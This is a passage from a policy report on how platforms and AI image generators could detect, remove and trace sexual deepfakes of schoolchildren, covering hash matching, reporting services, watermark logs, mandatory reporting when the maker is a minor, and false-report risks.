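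A platform can also accept near matches to catch edited copies, but it will mistakenly match more unrelated images. If the platform in this example allowed one digit to differ, 9 of the 256 possible fingerprints would match, or about one in 28. Real systems use much longer fingerprints to make accidental matches rare. Li and colleagues point out that some edited copies still get past these systems.

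NCMEC runs a free service for minors called Take It Down, which is separate from the Act despite the name. The child's device creates the fingerprint, so she doesn't have to send the picture to anyone. Participating platforms compare the fingerprint with files on their services. Harlan and colleagues found that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat directed people to this service, while X, Reddit and Google Search did not.

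Under-18s in the UK can report a picture through Report Remove. The IWF checks the picture and can add its fingerprint to a blocklist. According to Children of the Digital Age, the service received 420 reports of suspected fake or altered sexual imagery in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate more than doubled. The figures count reports, not children, and include pictures altered without AI. Some of the increase may be because more children know about the service.

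### Copies that a report doesn't reach

A child needs the file to create a fingerprint, and the girls at Sixth Ward didn't have the files when they reported the pictures. A recipient could create the fingerprint on his own phone, and a messaging app could build this into its report button so that nobody had to send the picture to the girl.

Fingerprinting known images also doesn't stop new ones. The Lancaster boys made roughly six images per girl, and each distinct image would need its own fingerprint. The Act only requires platforms to look for identical copies, so the girl or someone acting for her must report each new variant. Searching for her face would catch more variants but would require the kind of face registry discussed earlier.

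Copies on phones are even harder to remove. When a platform deletes a post, screenshots that pupils have already taken stay on their phones. A company also cannot compare pictures in encrypted chats with a list on its servers.

Classmates would remember the picture even if every copy were removed. Children of the Digital Age notes that rumours and sexual comments may continue after an image disappears, and that the child may share a classroom, bus or sports team with the people responsible. A platform can't fix this, but it could give the child a short written confirmation that it had removed a sexual picture of her, which she could show to a sceptical principal instead of the picture. Nobody appears to have tested this, but it might have helped the girls at Sixth Ward and Radnor who felt that adults did not believe them.

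### What the generator can add

A generator's operator may know who made a picture, even if the girl and her school don't. It could use this information in three steps:

- When it creates the picture, it adds an invisible mark containing a random number. It records the number in a private log with the account and the time.
- Anyone can submit a suspected fake on a page that doesn't require an account. Software reads the number and confirms whether the product made the picture, without revealing who used it.
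- The company blocks further edits of the original photo, restricts the account and keeps the record in case police or a court request it.

The mark needs to identify the individual picture, not just show that AI made it. Bengio and colleagues noted in January 2025 that recognising content as AI-generated does not necessarily prevent the harm. Most of the girl's classmates may already know that the picture is fake. Sophisticated users can also remove such marks or trick the detectors, so the company could keep a fingerprint of every picture as a backup.

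Such a log might have helped at Radnor, where investigators never saw the videos. It could also clear a boy whom other pupils had wrongly accused. However, it only identifies the account, and a friend may have borrowed the phone. It also creates a sensitive record of what every user has made, so the company should delete routine entries after a fixed period and limit staff access.

In response to a single report about a Grok picture, X could remove the post, stop Grok from editing that photo again and suspend the user. Fontana and colleagues include effective reporting mechanisms among the safeguards such systems need.

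A suspension can be too short to help. Li and colleagues interviewed someone who learned that Instagram had disabled an account impersonating them, but only for three days. The first time a boy makes an abusive picture of a classmate, an image generator could permanently block his account from editing photos of real people. This would target the abuse more directly than a short ban from the whole service, although he could open another account.

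### When the maker is a child

In the United States, a company that learns of apparent CSAM on its service must report it to NCMEC, even if the user is 13. A friend who reports a picture to get it removed may therefore end up involving the police. Children of the Digital Age notes that children may worry about identifying somebody they consider a friend. Fear of an arrest could make them even less willing to report.

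A company can't promise that the police won't get involved, so the reporting screen should say that the company may have to pass the information on. The company's report to NCMEC could include facts that help the authorities respond proportionately, since a boy who made one picture on a dare needs a different response from one who has been selling pictures of his classmates. Useful facts include the user's apparent age, the number of pictures and whether the user continued after a warning.

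The number of child suspects could be large. If 1% of teenagers had made a sexual deepfake of another minor, there would be 10,000 suspects for every million teenagers. In the Brazilian survey, 62 of 501 boys said they had created a sexual deepfake. The sample was not representative of all boys, and the survey doesn't show how many of the 62 had depicted minors. Only 62% of the boys were certain that creating a fake sexual image without consent was a crime, compared with 87% of the girls.

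Techdirt reports that police have arrested people for using Grok to produce CSAM, in some cases after X reported them to NCMEC. Company reports can therefore lead to arrests, but these cases don't show whether the same process works well for a 14-year-old. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish an intimate picture of a minor online to abuse or harass them, so pupils who post or forward such a picture could face charges even if somebody else made it.

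Counselling or a restorative programme, which some states already require for young or first-time offenders, seems a better default than prosecution for a first picture. Neither should depend on the girl agreeing to meet the boy or forgive him. To keep her safe, the school may also have to separate them long before anyone decides what should happen to him.

### False reports, private messages and lost evidence

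A fast removal system can remove the wrong content. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a helpline for victims, is concerned that the Act has no safeguards against false complaints, according to Harlan and colleagues. The Act also protects platforms that remove lawful content in good faith and doesn't require an appeals process. Indicator quotes Pfefferkorn, who calls the resulting incentive "shoot first, ask questions never" and worries about malicious reports against trans people and sex workers.

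For an apparent nude of a minor, it is better to hide the picture before reviewing the report, because a mistake only hides a legitimate post for a day or two. This is riskier for clothed pictures. A group of pupils could bully a girl by reporting every photo she posts of her swimming team, and an automatic system would hide them all. For clothed pictures, platforms should have a person review reports before hiding anything, let the uploader appeal, and act against people who repeatedly file false reports.

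Platforms should be careful not to punish children who report honestly. A participant in Li and colleagues' study reported a Discord user who had asked her for sexual images when she was a minor. Moderators banned her for "teen self-endangerment", and she could not use the service for several days. When she later reported to Reddit, she described only part of what had happened because she feared another ban.

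**Private messages.** Instagram recently removed end-to-end encryption from its messages. Harlan and colleagues note that this will make more content available for reporting and removal, though some advocates warn about the loss of privacy. A report button can provide some of the same benefit without giving the company access to everyone's chats, because the recipient's app can send only the message he chooses to report. This still requires someone in the group to be willing to report it.

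One participant's attempts to protect herself made it harder for her to report abuse. She deleted abusive messages on Discord, which removed the evidence she needed, and she repeatedly blocked and unblocked the person abusing her on Reddit, which prevented her from reporting him. Apps should let people report an account they have blocked. They could also offer a single button that hides a message from the child and sends the company a sealed copy with the sender's name and the time.

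Thorn advises adults helping a child to save messages, images and usernames where possible, but not to share the harmful content. But possessing a sexual picture of a minor may be illegal, and the girl may not want it on her phone. If the company kept a sealed copy, she could delete the picture immediately without losing the evidence.
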